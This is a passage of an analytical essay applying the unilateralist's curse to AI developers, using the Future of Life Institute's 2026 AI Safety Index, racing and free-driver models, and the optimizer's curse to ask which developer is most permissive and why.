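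The real disagreements between developers may be about how much harm to expect. Commercial reasons may partly explain why OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public when Anthropic held back Mythos, but the companies may also have disagreed about how much harm a wide release would do. Evidence can narrow such disagreements. For example, outside testers can measure how well safeguards hold up. Evidence is much harder to collect about the rare disasters that could account for most of the expected harm.

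The weights also depend on what other developers have already done. Suppose a fourth company publishes a model much like B's, so that B's wide release now adds little harm. With the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, B was first with 2.3, ahead of A with 1.9 and C with 1.8. If the weight on release falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the others stay the same, C moves from last to first with 1.5, ahead of B with 1.4 and A with 1.3, even though C has changed nothing. This breaks Arrow's fifth condition, because the order of B and C depends on what another company did.

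Hedden and Nebel discuss a similar example from the philosopher Susan Hurley. In a simple moral theory, the best outcome is the one with the highest total welfare, unless it would leave someone below a minimum level of resources, in which case equality matters more. Whether anyone falls below the minimum seems to change the weights of welfare and equality, though it isn't one of the listed dimensions. Hedden and Nebel suspect that such cases show the list is missing a dimension, and they suggest adding the number of people below the minimum.

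We could try the same with developers by replacing release breadth with the amount of dangerous capability that a release makes newly available. The weight could then stay fixed, but a company's setting on the new dimension would change whenever a rival published something similar, so it would no longer reflect only the company's own choice. There may be a well-defined most dangerous developer at a given moment, but which developer that is can change from one release to the next.

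### How nearly safety practices form one ranking

Experts grade AI companies despite these difficulties. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, which covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers examined evidence from before 4 June and gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six results to get an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0.

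| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
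| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall score gives the six domains equal weight. The nine companies form 36 pairs, and in 31 of them one company's grades are at least as good as the other's in every domain, so changing the weights wouldn't reverse their order. The five exceptions are Meta paired with Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and xAI paired with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. For example, Meta has better grades than Alibaba Cloud for risk assessment and governance but a worse one for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and actual incidents.

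The count of 31 pairs is too high because letter grades leave out small differences. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads in that domain and Anthropic leads in the other five, so neither is ahead on everything. Z.ai's letters are never better than Alibaba Cloud's, yet its overall score is 0.01 higher. Z.ai must therefore have a higher score in at least one domain where the two share a letter, while Alibaba Cloud is ahead on governance. Removing these two pairs leaves at most 29.

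In 18 of the 36 pairs, one company has a strictly better letter in all six domains, so small differences can't affect the result. Another 11 may be comparable, depending on the scores behind tied letters. This puts the share of comparable pairs between 50% and 81%. If the six domains ranked companies in unrelated orders, we would expect only about one comparable pair. In the model with normally distributed settings, a share of 50% would require a correlation between domains of roughly 0.75, and 81% would require more than 0.9, so safety practices come close to forming a single ranking.

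The ranking most clearly separates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the other six companies. All 18 of the certain pairs match a company from the first group with one from the second. Within each group, the order depends more on the weights. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best score in every domain, so it ranked first under any choice of weights. With the scores from seven months later, enough weight on risk assessment would put OpenAI ahead.

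Agreement between domains was lower in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, when only 13 of 21 pairs of companies were comparable by letter grade. The companies, indicators and reviewers have changed since then, so the rise to 31 of 36 may not show that practices have become more closely linked.

Part of the agreement may come from how much each company discloses. The institute relies mostly on public information, and says it can be hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that reveals little about them. A secretive company can therefore lose marks in every domain. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest overall scores. Answering the survey counts as one indicator, and the answers gave reviewers evidence for others.

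### Why safety grades don't measure permissiveness

The index mainly measures how companies test, govern and explain what they do, so Mistral's last place doesn't show that it is the most permissive developer. None of the index's domains measures how much compute companies use, how ambitious their capability targets are or how much autonomy they grant. The indicator closest to release breadth is whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

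The two rankings partly conflict on capability. The four companies with the best safety scores, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are also the ones the institute's conclusion names as the leaders "racing hardest toward the capability frontier". Several reviewers also described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, although these two have the highest grades for existential safety, a D+ each.

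Companies with better safety scores also tended to use more training compute. Seven of the nine companies have an estimate in the earlier table of training runs. They form 21 pairs, and in 15 of these the company with the better safety score had trained the larger model. Five of the six exceptions involve xAI, which trained the largest model on record and came seventh for safety. Mistral came last for safety and has the smallest estimated training run of the seven. The estimates are rough and mostly date from 2025, but they don't support using safety grades as a measure of restraint.

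The pattern makes sense, because a company that builds more dangerous models has more to test for and more reason to write down what it will do. Good safety practices may lower the expected harm from a developer's work, and a ranking by expected harm should give credit for them. But they don't make the developer's training runs smaller or its targets less ambitious, so Anthropic can have the best safety practices of the nine companies and still be among the most permissive on capability and internal autonomy.

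## Why the most permissive developer need not be the most optimistic

A developer can train larger models than a rival and still have the more pessimistic leader. Anthropic trains some of the world's most capable models, and the Future of Life Institute reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at roughly 25%. The institute also reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, thinks warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics". Mistral has the smallest estimated training run of the developers compared earlier.

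In the original model of the unilateralist's curse, the most permissive actor is also the most optimistic, because the actors that Bostrom and colleagues describe ignore self-interest and go ahead only if their estimate of the action's value is favourable. AI developers have other reasons to act, so the most permissive developer need not be the most optimistic.

### Four reasons for the same step

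A developer that takes a risky step may believe that the step is safe. But it may also think the step is dangerous and accept the danger more readily than others would, expect to profit from it, or expect a rival to take it anyway. A simple rule combines these reasons. Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that the step causes a disaster, w the cost it assigns to that disaster, g its gain from going ahead, and r the chance that a rival takes the step regardless. If a second developer taking the same step adds no further danger, as in the original model, holding back helps only when no rival acts. The developer therefore goes ahead if

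g > p × w × (1 − r)

The table applies this rule to four invented developers.

| Developer | Chance of disaster (p) | Cost of disaster (w) | Chance a rival acts anyway (r) | Expected cost of going ahead | Gain (g) | Goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 | No |
| B | 5% | 1,000 | 95% | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| C | 5% | 80 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| D | 5% | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 60 | Yes |

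A is the most optimistic about the danger and the only one that holds back. The others all think a disaster is five times as likely as A does. B goes ahead because of what it expects from rivals, C because it minds a disaster less, and D because it has more to gain.

A developer's reason for going ahead matters to anyone who wants to change its mind. Evidence that the chance of disaster was 7% would stop C and D but not B, which would carry on until the figure reached 10%. B would also stop if it put the chance of a rival acting below 90%, even if it learned nothing new about the danger.

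Real developers may resemble C in some respects. Elon Musk said in 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI going bad, and his company xAI later trained the largest model on record. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI risk, says that Musk and Amodei both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more and still think the benefits of AI outweigh the downsides. Other people could accept the same odds and conclude that nobody should build AI.

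Restraint is just as hard to interpret. Mistral may train smaller models because it has less money, and if so, we can't infer from their size how dangerous Mensch thinks larger ones would be.

### Optimistic about what?

Even a developer's belief about the danger is really several beliefs, and they bear on different choices.

| Question | Choices it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Can developers align very capable models, so that the models reliably do what people intend? | Training compute, capability target, autonomy |
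| Can anyone contain deliberate misuse? | Release breadth, access tiers |
| Will society adapt as AI spreads? | Release breadth, autonomy for customers |
| Does openness help defenders more than attackers? | Open weights |

A developer that is optimistic about alignment but worried about misuse has reason to train a very large model, let it run much of the company's research, and sell access only to customers the company has checked. Another developer, optimistic about misuse but worried about alignment, might publish the weights of a modest model and refuse to build a bigger one.

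A developer may be optimistic about misuse because it trusts its safeguards, or because it thinks misuse would do little damage even without them. Trust in safeguards is a good reason to offer a hosted model to everyone, but not to publish weights, since people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

**Alignment.** Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company builds a technology it fears. Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably, and that doing so could prove anything from very easy to impossible. If it was impossible, Anthropic said, nobody should build them. But it expected some of the worst problems to appear only in models close to human level, and some safety methods to work only on large models, so it concluded that safety researchers needed to work on the most advanced models.

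Anthropic was permissive on compute while openly unsure about alignment, but it was more cautious about release. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, then began to release Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. That decision depended on how dangerous Claude was and on what rivals had already released. In a later passage, which the online commenter kouteiheika quoted in December 2025, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. The bet involves some optimism, but about Anthropic compared with its rivals.

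OpenAI's case for gradual deployment relies more on society's ability to adapt. A series of releases, each somewhat more capable than the last, is meant to give people time to get used to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. By 2025 he was writing that "society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly", according to the Future of Life Institute. Confidence that society will adapt is a reason to release models early and widely, even if alignment is hard. In November 2025 OpenAI still called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that nobody should deploy one without being able to align and control it. Altman's confidence in society also has limits, since he said in 2026 that people would probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it.

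Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a 2024 interview that the thought of an untrustworthy government or company having a very strong AI kept him up at night. He described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk. Someone with those beliefs has a reason to publish weights, because no one gains an exclusive advantage from a model that everybody can run. But publishing the weights also gives the model to the untrustworthy actor, and Zuckerberg accepted that the worry about biological weapons made sense.

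The Future of Life Institute found that Meta put more emphasis on catastrophic risks after it reorganised its AI leadership in 2025. Alexandr Wang, who now leads its AI work, had warned before he joined that superintelligence could help rogue actors engineer biological weapons. This change in beliefs may partly explain why Meta keeps its Muse agent on its own servers instead of publishing the weights, but the company also has commercial reasons to do so.

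Mensch comes closest to saying that misuse would do little damage. In 2024 he argued that there was little scientific evidence for existential risk, including for the claim that language models could help produce biological weapons. This fits Mistral's practice of publishing weights. He also said that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Doubting that AI will become so capable can make someone as calm as confidence in alignment would. But Mensch does worry about AI's influence on how people think and vote, which he considers the biggest risk of the near future.

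Z.ai is the clearest case of permissiveness without general optimism. It publishes the weights of its leading models, yet its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He was the only leader of the nine companies in the institute's index to sign it. The two positions are consistent if Z.ai's current models are far enough from superintelligence that whether to publish them is a separate question from whether to build it.

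### When fear makes a developer go faster

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*, describes a race in which the fear of disaster doesn't slow anyone down and can even speed them up. Two players compete to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is aligned and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe, which costs each player D. In the version where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

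Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and the system has an 80% chance of being aligned. Each player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But compared with nobody deploying, the leader benefits only if the prize is worth more than 37.5, and the two players together benefit only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because a player there deploys despite expecting to end up worse off than if nobody had. If D doubles to 200, the region extends to 62.5, but the players still start to race at 12.5.

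This result depends on a strong assumption in the follower's payoff, that if one player waits, the other deploys a system just as likely to cause a catastrophe (r = 1 in the earlier rule). Safety improves with research time in the model, but the comparison holds that time fixed, so a player can't make the world safer by waiting. Tan defends this on the grounds that the race has already begun. He contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before any race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

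Tan then lets a player believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. Leading now has a further benefit, because it replaces a more dangerous deployment with a less dangerous one. The player prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than

(I − D × (π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

If the chance of alignment is 80% for the player and 70% for its rival, this threshold is 6.25 when D is 50. When D is 100 the threshold is zero, so the most worried player can end up racing the hardest, because it would deploy a system with no commercial value just to stop its rival from going first.

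General pessimism about alignment doesn't have the same effect. If the player lowers both chances by 50 points, to 30% and 20%, the threshold at a D of 50 rises from 6.25 to about 16.7. A player hurries because it trusts itself more than its rival, so even in this race hurrying depends on a kind of optimism, though not the kind in the original model.

The term "unilateralist's curse" doesn't fit Tan's formula, although Tan writes that the formula "formalizes" it. The original curse requires actors who disagree, while Tan's two players race even when they agree about everything. They also want a private prize and care who deploys. Most importantly, a higher estimate of the harm makes a player in Tan's formula more likely to go ahead, whereas it deters an actor in the original model. The two models still have some resemblance, because two players who each think their own system is safer can't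 both be right, and each acts on its own judgment at everyone's expense.

Sharing information helps with the original curse but would do nothing for players who already agree, so Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. In the example with a D of 100 and equal safety, giving the follower 40% of the prize would raise the racing threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two players together.

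### Competition or ordinary disagreement?

How much a permissive act reveals about a developer's beliefs depends on how strong such pressures are. Shulman and Matthew Barnett argued about this in May 2025, in the comments on Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025). Sharpe had suggested that everyone might privately think the race was madness but be unwilling to be the one urging caution.

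Barnett replied that the apparent race was "epistemic, not game-theoretic". He argued that companies move at different speeds because they disagree about the risks and about how much growth is worth. In his view, each company already weighs much of what society should, because extinction would kill the engineers and investors who caused it, and the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would reach nearly everybody. If Barnett is right, the most permissive developer is probably the most optimistic, or at least the one that most values what AI could bring.

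Barnett's argument draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a social planner balances faster growth against the chance of extinction. But the planner has no rivals, so the model can't be used to show that rivalry is unimportant. Tan's calculation also exposes a gap in the argument, because a catastrophe that would hit everyone deters a company only if the company can make it less likely by holding back.

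Shulman made a similar point in reply, that a company with competitors considers only the risk it adds to the risk they already create, while it keeps the large gains from being ahead. A company whose models are a few months behind might lose money on every customer while its rivals earn margins of 50%. Some leaders also fear what a particular rival would do with AGI, as Musk feared Google's leadership when he helped to found OpenAI. Each company can then justify adding a little more danger, which raises the level that the next one treats as normal. Shulman thought that most leaders who expect to build AGI would want a year or two for safety work if they had no competitors.

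Barnett answered that Musk was unusual, and that people like Google's Sundar Pichai mostly want ordinary profits. He granted that competition speeds up AI, but doubted that the resulting pace was much faster than would be best for society. He also argued that if companies really wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for international restraint while continuing to race, and he knew of no such lobbying.

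In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to pause AI development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). It added that without global coordination, companies would have to make safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, 2026). OpenAI also endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support one. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

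These statements favour Shulman's side. The companies made their support depend on rivals stopping too, which is what he would expect from people who feel trapped by competition. But a conditional promise costs little, and the money tells a more mixed story. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI guardrails. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped to set up a political group that has raised more than $125 million to fight "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. (OpenAI says that it doesn't directly fund such groups.)

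The two explanations can also work together. Shulman thought that the least worried companies set a higher level of risk and the others respond to it. In that case, the most optimistic developer may start a race that a more worried one ends up leading.

### Most optimistic about a particular step

The most optimistic actor is easiest to identify when everyone answers the same precise question, such as how likely a given model is to help someone carry out a deadly biological attack within five years. Developers rarely publish estimates for questions this precise. Amodei's 25% is for "catastrophic outcomes" and Musk's 10–20% is for AI going "bad", which may not mean the same thing. A company may also have no single view. Hassabis has said that it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be, while Pichai, who runs Google DeepMind's parent company, said in 2025 that the biggest risk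 could be missing out.

On a single dimension, the most optimistic developer can change from one step to the next. Suppose two developers estimate the value of releasing the same model in two ways.

| Developer | Hosted release | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | −5 |
| Y | +1 | −1 |

X trusts safeguards and fears losing them, so it expects more good from a hosted release than Y does, but also more harm from publishing the weights. X is therefore more optimistic about the first step and Y about the second, and neither is more optimistic about release breadth in general.

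A developer's overall estimate of how likely AI is to turn out well would be a poor guide to what it will do. The developer with the highest estimate might expect things to go well precisely because it expects companies to keep dangerous weights private, and so be the last to publish its own. Ranking developers by their combined optimism about alignment, misuse, adaptation and openness would again require someone to weight the four questions, and the developers disagree about which matters most.

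## How the curse works when there are several decisions

Different developers can be the most optimistic about different steps, so applying the curse to AI requires looking at each step separately and then at how the steps combine. Bostrom and colleagues mention one case with two steps, involving gene drives, which can spread an altered gene through a wild population. One scientist could release an altered organism while another publishes instructions for making it. Their model covers only a single step, so the extension to several steps here is an illustration built on that model, not a result from their paper.

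### Five developers and five harmful steps

Suppose five developers each face the same five steps, such as training a model of a certain size or publishing its weights. Every step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the developers judge each one as in the earlier single-step example.

At least one developer takes any given step 58% of the time, as in the original model. This figure depends only on the five errors about that step, so it is the same whether or not a developer that overrates one step tends to overrate the others.

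The chance of several steps happening together depends on how correlated each developer's errors are across the steps. At one extreme, each developer has a single level of optimism and makes the same error about all five steps. The most optimistic developer then takes either every step or none, so all five happen 58% of the time and none happen 42% of the time.

At the other extreme, a developer's error about one step is unrelated to its errors about the others. The group then makes 25 separate judgments, and one mistake is enough for a harmful step to happen. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.841^25, or 98.7%. The chance that all five steps happen is 0.578^5, or 6.5%, and when they do, different developers have usually taken different steps. The same developer takes all five in only about one in 2,000 cases.

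The table adds a middle case, in which a developer's errors on any two steps have a correlation of 0.5.

| Outcome | One level of optimism | Correlation of 0.5 | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one harmful step happens | 58% | 93% | 98.7% |
| All five happen | 58% | 17% | 6.5% |
| One developer takes all five | 58% | 7% | 0.05% |
| Average number of steps that happen | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

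Nobody has measured this correlation for real developers. Their leaders' statements suggest it is well below one, since several worry about alignment but are calm about misuse, or the reverse. Even if the correlation were 0.5, the chance of at least one harmful step would be much closer to the figure for unrelated errors than to the original 58%.

The correlation also affects whether a single developer is to blame. If each developer has one level of optimism across all decisions, then when any harmful step happens, there is a 69% chance that only one developer took any, so persuading that developer to hold back would have prevented all the harm. If a developer's errors on different decisions are unrelated, the chance is 9%. On average, 2.9 of the five developers then take at least one harmful step, and most of those take only one and look cautious on the other four decisions.

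Errors can be correlated between developers too, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. This makes it less likely that one developer will be much more optimistic than the rest. If any two developers' errors about a step had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one developer takes the step would fall from 58% to 41%.

### When one step is enough and when all are needed

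Mixed profiles make a disaster more likely if any one of the five steps could cause it, raising the chance from 58% to 98.7%. They make it less likely if all five steps are needed, and least likely of all if a single developer must take all five. If any three steps are enough, the chance with unrelated errors is 64%, still a little above 58%. If any four are needed, the chance drops to 30%. If each step does separate damage and the damage adds up, the expected total is the same in every case, because 2.9 steps happen on average.

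Engineers use the same arithmetic when several safeguards protect against one accident. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If an accident requires all ten to fail and the failures are independent, its probability is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is 10%, the same as with one technique. But if a single failure is enough to cause an accident, correlation lowers the risk. The probability is then 65% with independent failures and 10% with perfectly correlated ones.

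Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions in which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. One of the conditions is that a developer is unwilling or unable to accept a "safety tax", meaning whatever it must give up to make a system safe, often performance. Such a developer could easily be too permissive on several dimensions at once. Shared causes like this are a reason not to rely on the 0.05% figure, which depends on the assumption that a developer's mistakes are independent.

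The model also fits poorly when all five steps are needed to cause harm. The value of each step then depends on whether the others are taken, but the model gives each a fixed value of −1. A developer that knew the fifth step would never be taken might be right to take the other four.

### The combined maximum

Most of a developer's choices are matters of degree. Suppose each dimension has a right level, and every developer aims for it but misses by a random amount. These errors have a standard deviation of one and are uncorrelated across developers and dimensions. With five developers, the highest setting on each dimension is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the right level.

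Each developer has a 1 in 2 chance of being too permissive on any given dimension, and a 1 in 32 chance of being too permissive on all five. The chance that no developer among the five is too permissive on all five dimensions is therefore (31/32)^5, or about 85%.

The combined maximum is the list of the highest settings that any developer has chosen on each dimension. If errors are unrelated, it matches a single developer's profile only one time in 625. On a given dimension, the combined maximum is too permissive unless all five developers are at or below the right level, which happens one time in 32. The chance that it is too permissive on all five dimensions is therefore (31/32)^5, or 85%. Typically, then, at least one developer has gone too far on each dimension, even though every developer is careful enough on at least one dimension.

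If we add up the five dimensions, the combined maximum is on average 5.8 standard deviations above the right total. The single developer with the highest total is only 2.6 above it, so a regulator who watched just that developer would see less than half of the excess. With a correlation of 0.5 between dimensions, the developer's figure rises to 4.5, and watching one company would be much more informative. (These sums treat a standard deviation on one dimension as equivalent to a standard deviation on another, which is a choice of weights like any other.)

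For access tiers, the combined maximum is everything that at least one developer allows, so it can be more permissive than any developer's setting even on that one dimension. In the earlier example of two schemes that can't be ranked, it includes both hacking for security firms and advanced biology for researchers.

The public record for 2025 and 2026 shows part of a real combined maximum, which includes xAI's training run for Grok 4, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models, and the published weights of Z.ai and Mistral. No company had all three, and xAI's spending on Grok 4 didn't make Z.ai's downloadable model any stronger. The combined maximum is an upper bound on what developers have allowed so far, but it describes a real danger only to the extent that one company's choices can add to the effects of another's.

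### Free drivers

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman studies the cooling with aerosol particles that Bostrom and colleagues imagined, a case in which the highest setting does apply to everyone. He cites a rough estimate of $8 billion a year, which is cheap enough for one determined country to act alone. People often "free-ride" on a public good by letting others pay for it. Weitzman calls the opposite problem "free driving", because the country that wants the most cooling can impose it on the rest.

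In the model, each country i prefers some level of cooling x_i, and any country can add more at no cost. Nobody can easily remove the particles, so the world ends up with

y = max(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

which is one entry in a combined maximum. Only the country that wanted the most is satisfied. To measure the loss, Weitzman charges λ for each unit above what a country wants and 1 − λ for each unit below, and suggests setting λ at three-quarters because too much cooling may be more dangerous than too little.

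Suppose five countries of equal size prefer cooling levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. The free driver imposes 8, and the losses add up to 16.5. The best level for the group is 2, with total losses of 3. No cooling would lead to losses of 4.5, which is still better than the free driver's choice, though Weitzman notes that this won't always be so.

The free driver goes too far because it wants something different from the others. In the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants the same thing, but one actor misjudges the danger. The outcome is the highest setting either way, but better evidence could change that actor's mind and might not change a free driver's. Developers probably include both kinds. There can also be a different free driver on each of the five dimensions.

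The model assumes that the action costs almost nothing and that other actors cannot undo it. Publishing the weights of a finished AI model meets both conditions, since uploading files is cheap and nobody can recall the copies. Buying training compute does not meet the first condition. Eight billion dollars is a small sum for a large economy, but it is more than Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025, so money limits how far the most eager developer can go.

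Autonomy only partly meets the second condition, because a developer can usually turn an agent off but cannot undo what it has already done. If others can freely reverse an action, Weitzman's model has no definite outcome. Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder version of the curse in such cases, in which actors waste effort undoing one another's work or notice the damage too late.

### Highest, total or lowest

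The highest setting doesn't always decide how much harm occurs. Varian illustrates this with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If attackers can climb over a wall at its lowest point, the city's safety depends on the builder who makes the least effort. If the wall is equally strong everywhere, safety depends on the builders' total effort. If the city has several walls, one inside another, safety depends only on the highest wall.

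Varian's builders work for safety, so the builder who makes the least effort corresponds to the least cautious developer, the one with the highest setting on a scale of permissiveness. The bias in the outcome depends on which case applies. In the example with five developers who aim for the right level, the highest setting is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high and the lowest is 1.16 too low. The total is right on average because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

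The dimensions differ in which of these cases they resemble.

| Dimension | Setting that matters most |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Highest, for abilities that first appear in the largest models; total, if every large training run has its own chance of an accident |
| Capability target | Highest, if one dangerous system is enough |
| Release breadth | Highest, among models of similar capability |
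| Autonomy granted | Total, for ordinary mistakes; highest, if one uncontrolled agent could cause a disaster |
| Access tiers | Highest, for each capability and each group of users |

**Release and access.** A user who needs only one copy of a model, or one company willing to help, can choose the most permissive source. A second developer publishing an equally capable model adds little, just as a second country's aerosols add nothing in the original example. It makes sense to compare release settings only between models with similar abilities, because wide release matters more for a strong model.

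**Autonomy.** The risk depends on how much unsupervised work agents do in total, as well as on how much freedom each one has. If an agent does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, a million tasks will produce about 100 incidents, whether one company runs them all or ten companies share them. One developer's restraint reduces the total even if its rivals don't cut back. It can also offset another developer's excess, which it can't do when the outcome depends only on the most permissive developer.

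The total is right on average only if developers can err in both directions. For some tasks the right amount of autonomy is zero, and a developer can't grant less than that. If five developers aim for zero with random errors of the same spread, and any who would have gone below zero grant zero instead, their settings add up to about 2.0 standard deviations on average. So the curse returns in a weaker form for anything that nobody should do at all.

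Suppose a bank makes a large payment only if agents from five developers all approve it. The most cautious agent then decides, just as a single permanent member can veto a resolution in the UN Security Council. If a payment is worth +1 and the agents make the usual errors, at least one of them rejects it 58% of the time.

One developer's caution can also help everyone, like the one high wall in Varian's analysis that shelters a whole city. Mozilla fixed flaws in Firefox during its early access to Mythos Preview, so attackers can no longer exploit those flaws, whichever developer's model they use.

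Varian also shows how the least careful actor can make others less careful. Suppose that two developers each receive a payoff of 1 if a shared system is safe, and that x units of effort make it safe with probability 1 − e^(−x). Each unit of effort reduces the first developer's payoff by 0.1 and the second's by 0.5. Alone, the first would choose an effort of 2.3, which gives a 90% chance of safety, and the second would choose 0.69, which gives 50%. If only the lower effort counts, the first developer gains nothing by exceeding the second's 0.69, so at best both choose 0.69 and the chance of safety is 50%. If their total effort counts, the first developer makes all the effort and the chance is 90%.

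If AI developers reason like this, they will tend to move toward the most permissive setting any of them has chosen on a dimension. A company has less reason to keep a model private once a rival has published one much like it. This doesn't apply to autonomy where the total matters, because each company's restraint still prevents some incidents.

### Choosing the best-looking package

The analysis so far assumes that each developer judges every step separately. In practice, a developer compares packages, such as a large model with tight access or a smaller one with open weights, and picks whichever looks best. This adds a bias that would exist even if there were only one developer. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.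 The cause is the same as in the winner's curse, except that the selection is among options rather than bidders.

With three equally good options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The bias shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. It is 0.54 when their true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of the paper's figures. Across these three cases, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% to 92%.

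The bias grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook's figure of about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options. A developer with two settings on each of five dimensions has 32 packages to choose from.

The figure of two would be too high if the developer judged each dimension separately and added up the results, because packages that share a setting would also share the error in judging it. If the two settings on every dimension are equally good, the best-looking package is overrated by about 1.3 standard deviations of a package's total error. That is still more than the average amount by which the most optimistic of five developers overrates a single step.

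Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, an AI leaderboard where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would have overstated their quality by about two standard deviations of the scoring error. The versions surely differed, so some of the winner's lead was probably real. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the team also ran its own tests on Chatbot Arena and found that submitting several versions raised the best score.

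A package that looks better than it is can still be the best one available. If the errors are all equally large and the developer has to pick something, the highest estimate is usually still the best guess. Overestimation leads to harm when doing nothing is an option and would have been better. In the model with five harmful steps and unrelated errors, a single developer takes at least one of the steps 58% of the time, the same as the chance that at least one of five developers takes a single harmful step. The bias from having several packages and the bias from having several developers also combine. If five developers each look at five different packages, all equally good, the highest of the 25 estimates is too high by 1.97 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.16 for five estimates.

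The choice itself can be wrong when some packages are harder to judge than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of gold coins with an estimate written on each. One estimate is 50 and accurate to within a coin or so, while the other nine could be off by as many as 19. The highest of those nine is 60, but all nine boxes actually contain 45 coins, so someone who picks the highest estimate gets 45 coins instead of about 50. A developer might similarly compare a small change to its last release, whose effects it understands fairly well, with a new combination of settings that nobody has tried. It is more likely to rank the new combination first by mistake.

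Smith and Winkler correct for the curse by pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulling less reliable estimates harder. Suppose a developer expects packages to be worth zero on average, with a variance of 1. A new package has an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 3, and a familiar one has an estimate of 1.5 and an error variance of 0.5. The adjusted values are 3 × 1/(1 + 3), or 0.75, for the new package and 1.5 × 1/(1 + 0.5), or 1.0, for the familiar one, so the familiar package ranks higher.

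Another commenter objected that it isn't obvious what prior expectation to use. That problem is worst for frontier AI, where a developer may have no record of similar packages. A developer that starts with high expectations for new packages will adjust its estimates too little, so the correction can fail to reduce its general optimism.

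## How one developer's caution can be undone by another's release

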